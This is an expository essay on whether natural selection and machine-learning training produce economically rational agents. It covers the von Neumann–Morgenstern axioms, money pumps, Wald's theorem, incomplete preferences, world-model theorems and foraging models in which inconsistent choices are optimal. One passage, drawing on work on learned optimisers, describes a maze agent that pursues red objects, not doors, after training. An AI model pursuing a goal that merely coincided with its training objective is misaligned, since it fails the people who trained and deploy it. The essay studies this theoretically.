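# Does optimisation produce rational agents, and what irrationality does it leave behind?

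## What does it mean to call an optimised system rational or irrational?

An optimised system comes from a search that keeps whatever scores well. Natural selection is one such search. Animals whose behaviour leads to more surviving offspring pass on more of their genes, and that behaviour spreads over many generations. Machine-learning training is another, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction improves the score of its outputs. Both processes produce systems that seem to choose sensibly among their options, and biologists and computer scientists call them "rational", a word borrowed from the theory of human choice.

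"Rational" has at least two meanings here. A system may be rational in that its choices and beliefs are consistent, or in that its behaviour scores well on the measure it was optimised for. People easily confuse the two, but a system can be rational in one sense and not the other, so each needs its own definition.

### The axioms of expected utility

Decision theory defines consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a minimal account of rationality. The theory concerns how an agent's desires and beliefs fit together, and leaves aside whether the desires are good or the beliefs well founded. Its best-known form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out four conditions, or axioms, on preferences among "lotteries", meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities.

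Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. A diner meets this requirement for soup and salad if she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone comparing teaching two more people to read with helping two more people reach the age of sixty may not rank them at all, even as equals, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that. Most decision theorists require only that she could add the missing ranking without violating the other axioms. If researchers infer preferences from choices alone, as they usually do with animals, completeness holds automatically, because the subject always ends up with one of the options.

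Transitivity requires that anyone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. A car buyer breaks this axiom if she prefers the second car to the first because it is faster, the third to the second because it is safer, and the first to the third because it is prettier. The usual argument against such preferences is that she would accept a series of trades that leaves her certainly worse off, known as a "money pump". Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, defend preferences like hers by arguing that different features can matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option doesn't depend on what it is compared with, and that if the comparison changes something about the option, the description should include that change.

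Continuity says, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse any chance of it, however small. More precisely, if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny chance of death for a small gain, even if they say they would never risk their lives for $10.

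Lotteries of this sort also let an observer measure how strong preferences are relative to one another. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set her utility for Amsterdam at 0 and for Cardiff at 1, her utility for Bangkok is 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would do just as well, but the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities are not arbitrary.

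Independence, the last axiom, says that mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing leaves their order unchanged. Someone who likes tea better than coffee should also prefer "tea if the café is open, nothing if it is shut" to "coffee if the café is open, nothing if it is shut". This sounds harmless, and it is the axiom that people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais found the classic case in the early 1950s. Here is a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which comes up at random:

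| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, since they would hate to miss a sure $2400, and also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. But the last column is the same within each pair, and without it gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. Preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 requires that 0.34·u($2400) be greater than 0.33·u($2500) + 0.01·u($0), while preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 requires the reverse. No set of utilities can satisfy both conditions, yet many people keep both preferences after reviewing their choices.

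Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. An observer can therefore describe such an agent as maximising expected utility, but the agent need not calculate anything or store a utility function, and even a table of ready-made responses could satisfy the axioms.

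Outside casinos, an agent is rarely given the probabilities of outcomes and has to supply her own, so consistency applies to her beliefs as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the conditions: no probability is below zero, a logical certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day a 40% chance breaks these rules. A bookmaker could sell her a pair of bets at her own odds that would lose her money whatever the weather (a "Dutch book"). The statistician Bruno de Finetti called beliefs coherent if nobody can do this to them. Coherence is a weak requirement because coherent beliefs can still be inaccurate. A forecaster in Bergen, where it rains often, would be coherent even if she gave rain a 0% chance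 and a dry day a 100% chance every day.

### Economic and biological rationality

Economists call an agent rational if its choices meet conditions of this sort, whatever it wants. The biologist Alex Kacelnik named this economic rationality and distinguished it from biological rationality, which concerns fitness, roughly an animal's success in leaving descendants. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, adopt the distinction and point out that an economist starts from preferences and constructs a utility function, whereas a behavioural ecologist starts from the fitness consequences of each option and derives what the animal ought to prefer.

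Their list of axioms for animals is shorter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It includes transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third option must not change the preference between the first two. This differs from the independence axiom above, which is about adding the same chance of another outcome to both options. Wild rufous hummingbirds seem to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They prefer the flower with less variable nectar when offered two, but the one with intermediate variability when offered three.

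An animal can have either kind of rationality without the other. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) gives an example of each, both drawn from Kacelnik and his co-authors. Some foragers occasionally try a food source that currently yields less, which lets them notice when conditions change. This habit serves them well, although it makes their choices look intransitive. Female ruffs, a type of wading bird, end up worse off when they follow a standard consistency rule, under which the relative popularity of two options does not depend on what else is available.

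Berg and Gigerenzer add a human example, adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A shopper prefers item a to item b and item b to item c, but she doesn't have time to read a long catalogue, so she looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue begins with c and ends with b, she picks b, although a is also in it. If the same items are reordered so that a comes first and c last, she picks a, although b is available. Her choices imply that she ranks b above a and also a above b, but the rule may still be a reasonable one for someone with little time.

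The axioms can also be hard to violate, because they restrict only how choices combine. Any single choice satisfies them, however self-destructive it is. A person who picks one item from {a, b, c} and one from {c, d, e} is consistent whatever she picks, because the two menus share only one item. Consistency also depends on how the observer labels the options. Someone who takes an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday is inconsistent if the options are labelled "apple" and "orange", but not if the labels include the day.

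Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that researchers should stop using the axioms as the standard for rationality. Their cases don't quite support that conclusion. The cases show that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well, but researchers still have to measure how often one occurs without the other, and whether inconsistency is usually harmless or usually harmful.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Kacelnik described biological rationality as "consistent fitness maximization". Berg and Gigerenzer point out that this makes every biologically rational behaviour economically rational by stipulation. A looser definition is more useful, on which behaviour is biologically rational if it maximises fitness in the environment where it evolved, whether or not it satisfies the economic axioms. Definitions of "irrational" vary too. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in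 *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, define it as acting in a way that is not optimal, while Huneman and Martens use it for biologically rational creatures that break the economic axioms. The forager that samples the poorer food source is irrational by only one of these two definitions.

A network's counterpart to fitness is its training score. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no agreed definition of a rational agent in the field. They also argue that language models, which learn by predicting text, look irrational because researchers judge them by measures other than their training goals. This is partly right, since a model trained to continue human writing scores better by reproducing the fallacies in that writing. But their argument seems too generous as a general explanation, because a model that contradicts itself may also be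 doing badly at its training task.

### Optimisers and what they produce

Huneman and Martens note that biologists who liken natural selection to rational choice can have two different choosers in mind. The chooser is selection itself when they explain the size of a tree's leaves, but the bird when they explain what a bird eats. The same ambiguity arises with machines, and three terms help avoid it. The optimiser is the outer process that selects or adjusts a system by a score, and the selected objective is that score. The learned system is the result, such as an animal or a trained network.

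A learned system may or may not do any optimising of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A learned system that does this is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer", coined as the opposite of "meta". (Elsewhere in machine learning, "learned optimizer" means a network whose assigned job is to train other networks.) "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

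In evolution, natural selection is the optimiser and organisms are the learned systems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that plants carry out ready-made responses that selection has favoured, without trying to achieve anything. Humans do that too, but they also imagine the results of various actions and pick the one that leads to what they want, which makes them learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy does not hold up under close scrutiny. One obvious problem is that natural selection does not store its objective anywhere.

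Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, fits the definition more closely. It searches through possible settings of a network's weights by measuring the network's error on a batch of examples, changing each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce that error, and repeating. The network is the learned system. A network that labels photographs generally does no searching of its own, but one that predicted the outcomes of several plans and acted on the plan that scored best on some internal measure would be a learned optimiser.

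Neither process requires the learned system to contain the objective that shaped it. The optimiser responds to scores, so any internal machinery that produces good scores will do. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap has no goal. Learned systems can also lack goals, or they can pursue a goal that merely coincided with the selected objective during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, which provide no basis for selecting one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects.

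A couple who decide not to have children are a human example. Their decision lowers their reproductive success, the criterion on which evolution selected human brains, but their preferences may still satisfy every axiom on the list.

A learned optimiser has a goal and searches for ways to reach it, but this may not make it consistent. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but they call it unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not settle this, because it starts from preferences that already satisfy the axioms and does not show what sort of machinery would produce them.

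### Where inconsistency could come from

Call the departures from economic rationality that survive optimisation residual irrationality. Whether a given departure also costs the system anything in terms of the selected objective is a separate matter, to settle case by case. For animals, Fawcett and colleagues mention errors too cheap for selection to remove, constraints on the mechanisms of decision, and rules adapted to a world more complicated than the laboratory. With trained networks in the picture as well, four sources look possible:

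- The selected objective may reward the inconsistency, so that a system which breaks the axioms outscores one that keeps them.
- Consistency may cost too much computation, and a cheap rule that is sometimes inconsistent may be the best that the available time and hardware allow.
- Training may never have corrected the inconsistency, because the situations that would expose it were rare or absent, or because mistakes in them barely moved the score.
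- The learned values may conflict, so that different situations bring different ones to the fore and the resulting choices fit no single ranking.

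## Why would optimisation produce rational behaviour at all?

All four would be exceptions to a general tendency towards consistency, and that tendency needs its own argument. The usual argument is that inconsistent agents waste things they need, so a search that keeps whatever scores well should remove the inconsistency.

### How inconsistency wastes resources

Suppose a collector prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. She starts with C. A dealer charges her £1 to swap C for B, another £1 to swap B for A, and another £1 to swap A for C. She has C again and is £3 poorer. If her preferences don't change, the dealer can repeat the cycle ten times and earn £30.

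She approved of every trade, yet she would have done better to refuse them all. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated, because another available strategy is better in some way she cares about and worse in none. This criticism doesn't depend on which item is best, since any of the six strict rankings of A, B and C would have stopped the dealer.

Inconsistency can also be wasteful in cases that look less contrived, where there is no dealer. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one child. Hygiene training for nurses would cost $10,000 and save an expected 100 people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he could save more lives with the same money.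 To rule out every such improvement, he has to act as if a life had the same price throughout his budget (apart from options too large for the money he has left). He can do this without having a price in mind, and even if he finds the idea offensive.

The argument also applies to goods that an agent values separately. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3.

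People who violate independence, the axiom that Allais's subjects broke, can also be money-pumped. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky imagines offering such a person a switch set to the certain $1 million. He will then toss a coin, paying her nothing if it lands heads and whatever the switch selects if it lands tails. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble, which gives her a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, she now prefers the certain $1 million to the 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she loses one penny if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

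Continuity is harder to defend in this way. Someone who violates it may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of some terrible outcome, and would still pay it however small the risk became. That may be foolish, but it isn't a certain loss, because the penny slightly reduces the risk.

Beliefs can be as wasteful as preferences, since incoherent ones leave an agent open to a Dutch book.

Yudkowsky admits that such examples are not proofs. As far as he understands it, the real argument is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. It concerns policies, meaning rules that fix an action for each possible observation. A small case shows the idea. A farmer can plant rice, sorghum or potatoes, with these harvests:

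| | Wet year | Dry year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rice | 4 | 0 |
| Sorghum | 0 | 4 |
| Potatoes | 1 | 1 |
| Half rice, half sorghum | 2 | 2 |

The divided field does better than potatoes in both kinds of year, even though potatoes look like a cautious choice. In this example, potatoes, the dominated crop, are also the only crop that is never the best choice on average, whatever the probability of a wet year. If that probability is one half or more, rice averages at least 2, and if it is lower, sorghum averages more than 2.

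Wald proved that this holds much more generally. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities that gives every possible state of the world a chance above zero. A farmer who plants only rice behaves as if she thought a wet year likely, even if she has never considered how likely one is. Yudkowsky similarly concludes that if we can't catch a machine wasting things that further its goals, we can describe it as an expected-utility maximiser. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people might not be able to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine far more intelligent than they are.

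### From dominated to selected against

Wald's theorem compares policies but doesn't cover where they come from. To predict how animals or networks will behave from it, we also need a premise about how the optimiser treats dominated policies. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed looking for "selection theorems", which would show what kinds of agent a given sort of environment selects for. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to his work, illustrates the idea with two robots that mop and polish floors. Robot A rates a polished floor as cleanest until the polish is on, then rates the floor as cleaner without it, so it keeps applying and removing polish. Robot B finishes the room and moves on. A builder who keeps the better prototype at each stage will end up with robots like B, even without knowing any decision theory.

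The same introduction restates the coherence argument as a selection theorem. It assumes that the environment selects agents by how much they accumulate of some resource, which must be interchangeable and measurable. Agents distinguish possible states of the world, and their actions are bets that use up some of the resource and return an amount that depends on which state is actual. Under those conditions, the best way of choosing is equivalent to maximising the expected amount of the resource. These assumptions fit a trader's money fairly well but fit reproductive fitness badly, because fitness is a quantity biologists calculate, not a stock that an animal can draw on. In other versions of the set-up, committees of subagents with different utility functions can do as well as a single maximiser.

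These results depend mostly on there being a single score. Suppose farms survive according to their average harvest, and one year in ten is wet. The best policy is by definition the one with the highest average harvest at those frequencies, so it looks like the choice of someone who values grain and gives a wet year a 10% chance. A farm that grows only rice averages 0.4, and one that grows only sorghum averages 3.6. The rice farm is not dominated, because it does better in a wet year, but it will soon go out of business. Selection can therefore be stricter than Wald's theorem, because it penalises inaccurate beliefs as well as incoherent ones.

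The strategy with the highest average payoff can still ruin almost everyone who uses it. Suppose gamblers repeatedly stake part of their wealth on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 60% and otherwise loses it. Staking everything every time gives the highest expected wealth, about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten rounds, but only 0.6% of gamblers who do this still have any money by then. Those who stake a fifth of their wealth each time grow it by about 2% a round in the long run, faster than with any other fixed share. This is the Kelly criterion, and it amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The gamblers who do best in the long run would therefore appear to have logarithmic utility, whatever they actually care about.

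Selection can also be less strict than Wald's theorem. Suppose the collector meets the dealer once in 10,000 decisions and goes round her cycle once, losing 3, or 0.0003 per decision. Suppose too that keeping her preferences consistent would take time, energy or memory worth 0.001 per decision. Consistency would then leave her 0.0007 worse off per decision, so selection would favour the collector with the cycle. Consistency would leave her better off only if she met the dealer more than once in every 3,000 decisions, or went round at least four times at each meeting. Repeated rounds matter because a dealer who profits from her has a reason to trade with her again. But a cycle that nobody exploits causes no loss, and both the trading losses and the resources used for consistency matter only as far as they affect the objective being selected for.

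Competitive institutions seem to tolerate such costs. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent. For example, if three directors rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote even though firms face strong pressure to avoid waste. Presumably rivals rarely get the chance to exploit the cycle, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

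The same doubts apply to advanced AI. Its developers will work hard to make it competent, and a system that anyone could drain of resources by offering it trades would not be competent. But to exploit a system this way, someone has to know its preferences and control the goods it wants, and most real exploitation relies instead on lies, threats or better information. A perfectly consistent investor can still lose everything to a fraudster, so effort spent on removing the last preference cycles might do more good if it went into detecting fraud. The argument therefore supports a weaker prediction than full coherence. Optimisation should make systems roughly consistent in common situations where mistakes have serious consequences, if consistency there is easy enough to achieve.

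### Does coherence tell us anything about behaviour?

Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, has objected that coherence excludes no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that exact history above every other. The collector may enjoy trading in circles, and an agent that only twitches might care about having twitched in exactly that order. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. If she wanted a few days in Paris, she hasn't paid for nothing.

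Grace nonetheless argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Her conclusion is easier to defend for optimised systems than for agents in general. Shah's objection works because we can choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour, but an optimiser's score is already fixed. A bird that burns the energy it needs for breeding by flying in circles leaves fewer chicks, even if some utility function ranks circling above everything else. Shah is right that we can't infer an agent's goals from its coherence alone, but wasted resources still lower the score, which is all the selection argument requires.

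### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step of the argument. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that certain theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about domination. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern domination, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps might support the claim, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent will behave, so their conclusions are not theorems.

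Thornley concentrates on completeness. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot makes the agent prefer it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it. John Wentworth and David Lorell show this in *Why Not Subagents?* with a diner who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both, so pepperoni and mushroom would have equal utility, which contradicts the diner's preference for pepperoni.

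Thornley argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness if it never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Following this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose a woman has the egg and a dollar. Her preferences allow her, but don't require her, to swap them for the album and later swap the album for the egg alone, which would lose her the dollar. Under the policy, once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

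If an agent lacks that knowledge or can't reason ahead, Thornley blames the loss on its ignorance, not its preferences. This is a reasonable reply in a debate about what rationality requires, but it doesn't help an animal or a network under selection, which loses the dollar whatever the reason. An agent that follows the policy also has to remember what it has turned down, which takes resources.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalises the defence. It starts from Strong Maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent using this rule discards every option that is strictly worse than another, and then every option that it regards as equal to a discarded one. Petersen shows that this isn't always enough when an agent plans by working backwards through a series of choices. He therefore also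 requires the agent to choose, from the plans that are acceptable now, one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. He proves that an agent who plans backwards with this added restriction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

The rule might still gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones, so that the agent ends up behaving like an ordinary maximiser. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices it may face. For example, a mule that can't rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay, because either plan was acceptable at the start. If unforeseen options turn up, the agent may come to act as if it had some of the missing preferences, but he proves a limit on how many.

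Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the beginning. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, and he cares about what it does, not what it might have done. His reply doesn't refute Petersen's theorem, which shows that gaps don't expose an agent to losses if it follows Petersen's rule. But it matters for selection, because if agents with and without gaps behave identically, they get the same score, and the optimiser can't favour either.

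Selection can close a gap in an agent's preferences even when no money pump exploits it. Suppose the egg is worth 5 on the selected objective and the album is worth 3. An agent that has no preference between them and picks each half the time averages 4, while an agent that always picks the egg averages 5. The agent with the gap never follows a strategy that is dominated by its own standards, but it still scores worse. If the two options were worth 5.01 and 5, the gap would lower the average score by only 0.005 per choice, and the optimiser might never remove it. We should therefore expect learned systems to have fairly complete preferences over options that differ a lot in score, and perhaps many gaps elsewhere.

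### What capable systems have to know about the world

So far, the case for rational behaviour has rested on the disadvantages of inconsistency. Researchers have also proved theorems about what a system must have learned about the world if it performs well in many different situations.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps choosing well after its environment changes. Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. She rates the nuisance of carrying it at 3 and of getting wet at 10, so she should carry it if the chance of rain is above 30%. To find out what chance she gives rain on an ordinary day, we tell her that a machine will prevent rain on some fraction of days, and raise that fraction until she leaves the umbrella at home. If she switches at 40%, then 60% of the ordinary chance equals 30%, so she puts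 the ordinary chance at 50%. We can work out this probability from her choices even if she has never put a number on it.

The proof uses the same idea with many variables. Richens and Everitt change the environment in various ways, mix the changes in different proportions, and find the mixtures at which the best decision changes. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, these mixtures determine which variables cause which and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's utility. An approximate version holds for agents that are not optimal. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. If the umbrella carrier may lose up to 0.3 through a poor choice, a switch at 40% shows only that the ordinary chance of rain is between 45% and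 55%. Weak causal links may be missed altogether. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Their assumptions are fairly restrictive. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the world that determine its utility, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. This excludes most tasks in which an agent moves things. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, and the agent must do well across a large set of changes, each of which alters a variable without regard to the others.

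A later theorem covers agents that do act on their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The effects of actions have fixed probabilities, and the agent can observe everything. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem also assumes that, for every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

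An observer can then work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a lever sometimes lights a lamp. Offer the agent two ways to succeed over 100 presses: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. The agent has to commit to one with its opening action, and a competent agent will usually pick the likelier. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is around 70, the lever works about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that, for an outcome with true probability p, the error in an estimate of this kind is at most

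√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has probability p = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals of depth n = 101, the error in the agent's encoded probability is at most about 0.075. Raising n to 10,001 reduces this bound to 0.0075. At that depth, even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, must have encoded the probability to within about 0.022. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For p = 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent may therefore do well without knowing much about rare events.

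The result depends on planning ahead. Some agents are optimal only for goals they must reach with their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of these agents put no useful bounds on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which lever is more reliable, but not how reliable either one is. In experiments, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. The method recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumption of competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the conditions in its title and to less general agents.

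*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly, for an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. They prove that an observer could extract this approximation from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent's network stores it in one place or uses it to choose actions.

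The theorems give a stronger reason to expect accurate beliefs than money pumps give to expect consistent preferences, because they start from the agent's competence and don't require anyone to offer it exploitative trades. They don't guarantee perfectly coherent beliefs, because each estimate may be slightly off, so the estimated probabilities of an action's possible results may not add up to exactly 1.

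These results establish much less about preferences. Richens and colleagues deliberately assume only that the agent is competent, not that it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they note current agents do not. For any one goal, an agent with δ close to 0 acts almost like an expected-utility maximiser that assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure. But the goal comes from outside, and the theorem does not restrict how the agent would choose among goals of its own. It would apply to a delivery robot that can reach any depot its owner names but, left to itself, prefers the north depot to the south, the south to the east, and the east to the north.

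## Can the most successful strategy break the rules of rational choice?

The delivery robot gains nothing from its cycle of preferences, but some cycles do raise the score. Behavioural ecologists have built models in which the animal that collects the most food, or leaves the most descendants, makes choices that an experimenter would record as violations of transitivity or of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. These animals have enough time to think and no gaps in their experience, and they violate the axioms because doing so gets them more food or more descendants.

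### Food that comes and goes

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) models a forager that maximises its long-term rate of food gain, and shows that its choices can violate both principles. The result depends on two premises, according to the University of Bristol's announcement of the paper, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*. The options available now must indicate which will be available in the near future, and at least one food must take a different time to handle from the others.

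In their model, foods appear and disappear with certain probabilities. A simpler example with fixed times shows how a cycle can arise. Suppose a bird can always find 1 unit of food a minute elsewhere, and sometimes comes across two of these foods together:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | How long it stays if left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 units | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | 8 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
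| C | 3 units | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

If the bird finds A and B, it should eat A. It can't have both, because each would disappear while the bird ate the other, and A has more energy. If it finds B and C, it should eat B, which gives 8 units in four minutes, while C followed by two minutes of searching elsewhere gives 5. But if it finds A and C, it should start with C. A will still be there two minutes later, so the bird can eat both and get 13 units in six minutes. If it started with A, it would lose C, and A followed by two minutes of searching elsewhere gives only 12.

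The bird therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and it would get less food if it changed any of these choices. A dealer can't exploit the cycle as long as the foods behave as shown in the table, but he could by taking A away as soon as the bird turned to C.

The independence of irrelevant alternatives can fail for the same reason. The University of Bristol's example is a property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. To put numbers on it, suppose house A would earn her £30,000 in four months and house B would earn £60,000 in a year. If nothing else is for sale, she should buy B. Now suppose house C is also for sale. It would earn £40,000 in eight months and will still be available in four months. She should now buy A and then C, earning £70,000 over the year. C is a worse purchase than B, but adding it changes her best first purchase from B to A.

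An option can have this effect even if the animal would use it only as a last resort. Fawcett and colleagues describe foragers whose richer food sources are also more dangerous. For example, a small bird with enough reserves to last until tomorrow might choose between a hedge and a lawn. The hedge is safe but has food only half the time. The lawn always has food, but a cat kills 15% of the birds that visit. If the bird finds food today and isn't killed, it will survive. If it finds none, it will be so weak tomorrow that feeding in either place won't save it. Its chance of survival is 85% on the lawn and 50% in the hedge, so it should go to the lawn.

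Suppose there is also a bird table with enough food to save even a starving bird, but the cat kills 20% of the birds that visit it. Going there today would give the bird an 80% chance of survival, which is worse than the lawn. But the bird can try the hedge today and go to the table tomorrow if it finds nothing. That gives it a 50% chance of feeding safely at the hedge, plus half of 80% from the table, or a 90% chance of survival. The hedge is now the best choice because the bird can fall back on the table.

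This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an animal choose one of the existing options more often. The insurance works only if the table's presence today makes it more likely to be there tomorrow, but it needn't be certain to remain. Trimmer found that optimal choices can violate regularity under a wider range of conditions when options don't always persist. Fawcett and colleagues reject an earlier claim that animals that violate regularity could outcompete consistent ones even if today's options carried no information about tomorrow's. The model behind that claim left out rules that depend on how hungry the animal is, and the best rule is one of those.

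### Risks that a whole population shares

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) describes a case in which selection favours individuals that, unlike the animals in these examples, don't do as well for themselves as they can. Animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In a sunny generation, those in the valley have three offspring each and those on the plateau have none. In a rainy generation, the valley floods and the results are reversed. Each generation is sunny with probability 0.75, the weather is the same for every animal, and none of them can predict it.

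An individual that wants as many offspring as possible should nest in the valley, where it can expect 2.25, against 0.75 on the plateau. But suppose offspring inherit their parents' habits, and a fraction f of a lineage nests in the valley. A sunny generation multiplies the lineage by 3f and a rainy one by 3(1 − f). Over many generations, about three quarters of them sunny, the average growth in the logarithm of its numbers is

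ln 3 + 0.75 ln f + 0.25 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.75. The most successful lineage therefore sends three quarters of its members to the valley, matching the probability of sun. If f = 1, the first rain kills every chick, so the last term is minus infinity.

The result changes if each nest has its own weather. In a large population, three quarters of nests are then sunny in every generation, so the lineage multiplies by 3(0.75f + 0.25(1 − f)) per generation. This factor rises steadily with f, so always choosing the valley is best. The table shows growth per generation under both assumptions and the results of Brennan and Lo's simulation, which used shared weather and started with ten individuals of each type.

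| Share nesting in the valley | Long-run growth, shared weather | Simulated number after 25 generations | Growth, separate weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −15% | 0 | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 61,131 | 50% |
| 75% | 71% | 173,996,290 | 88% |
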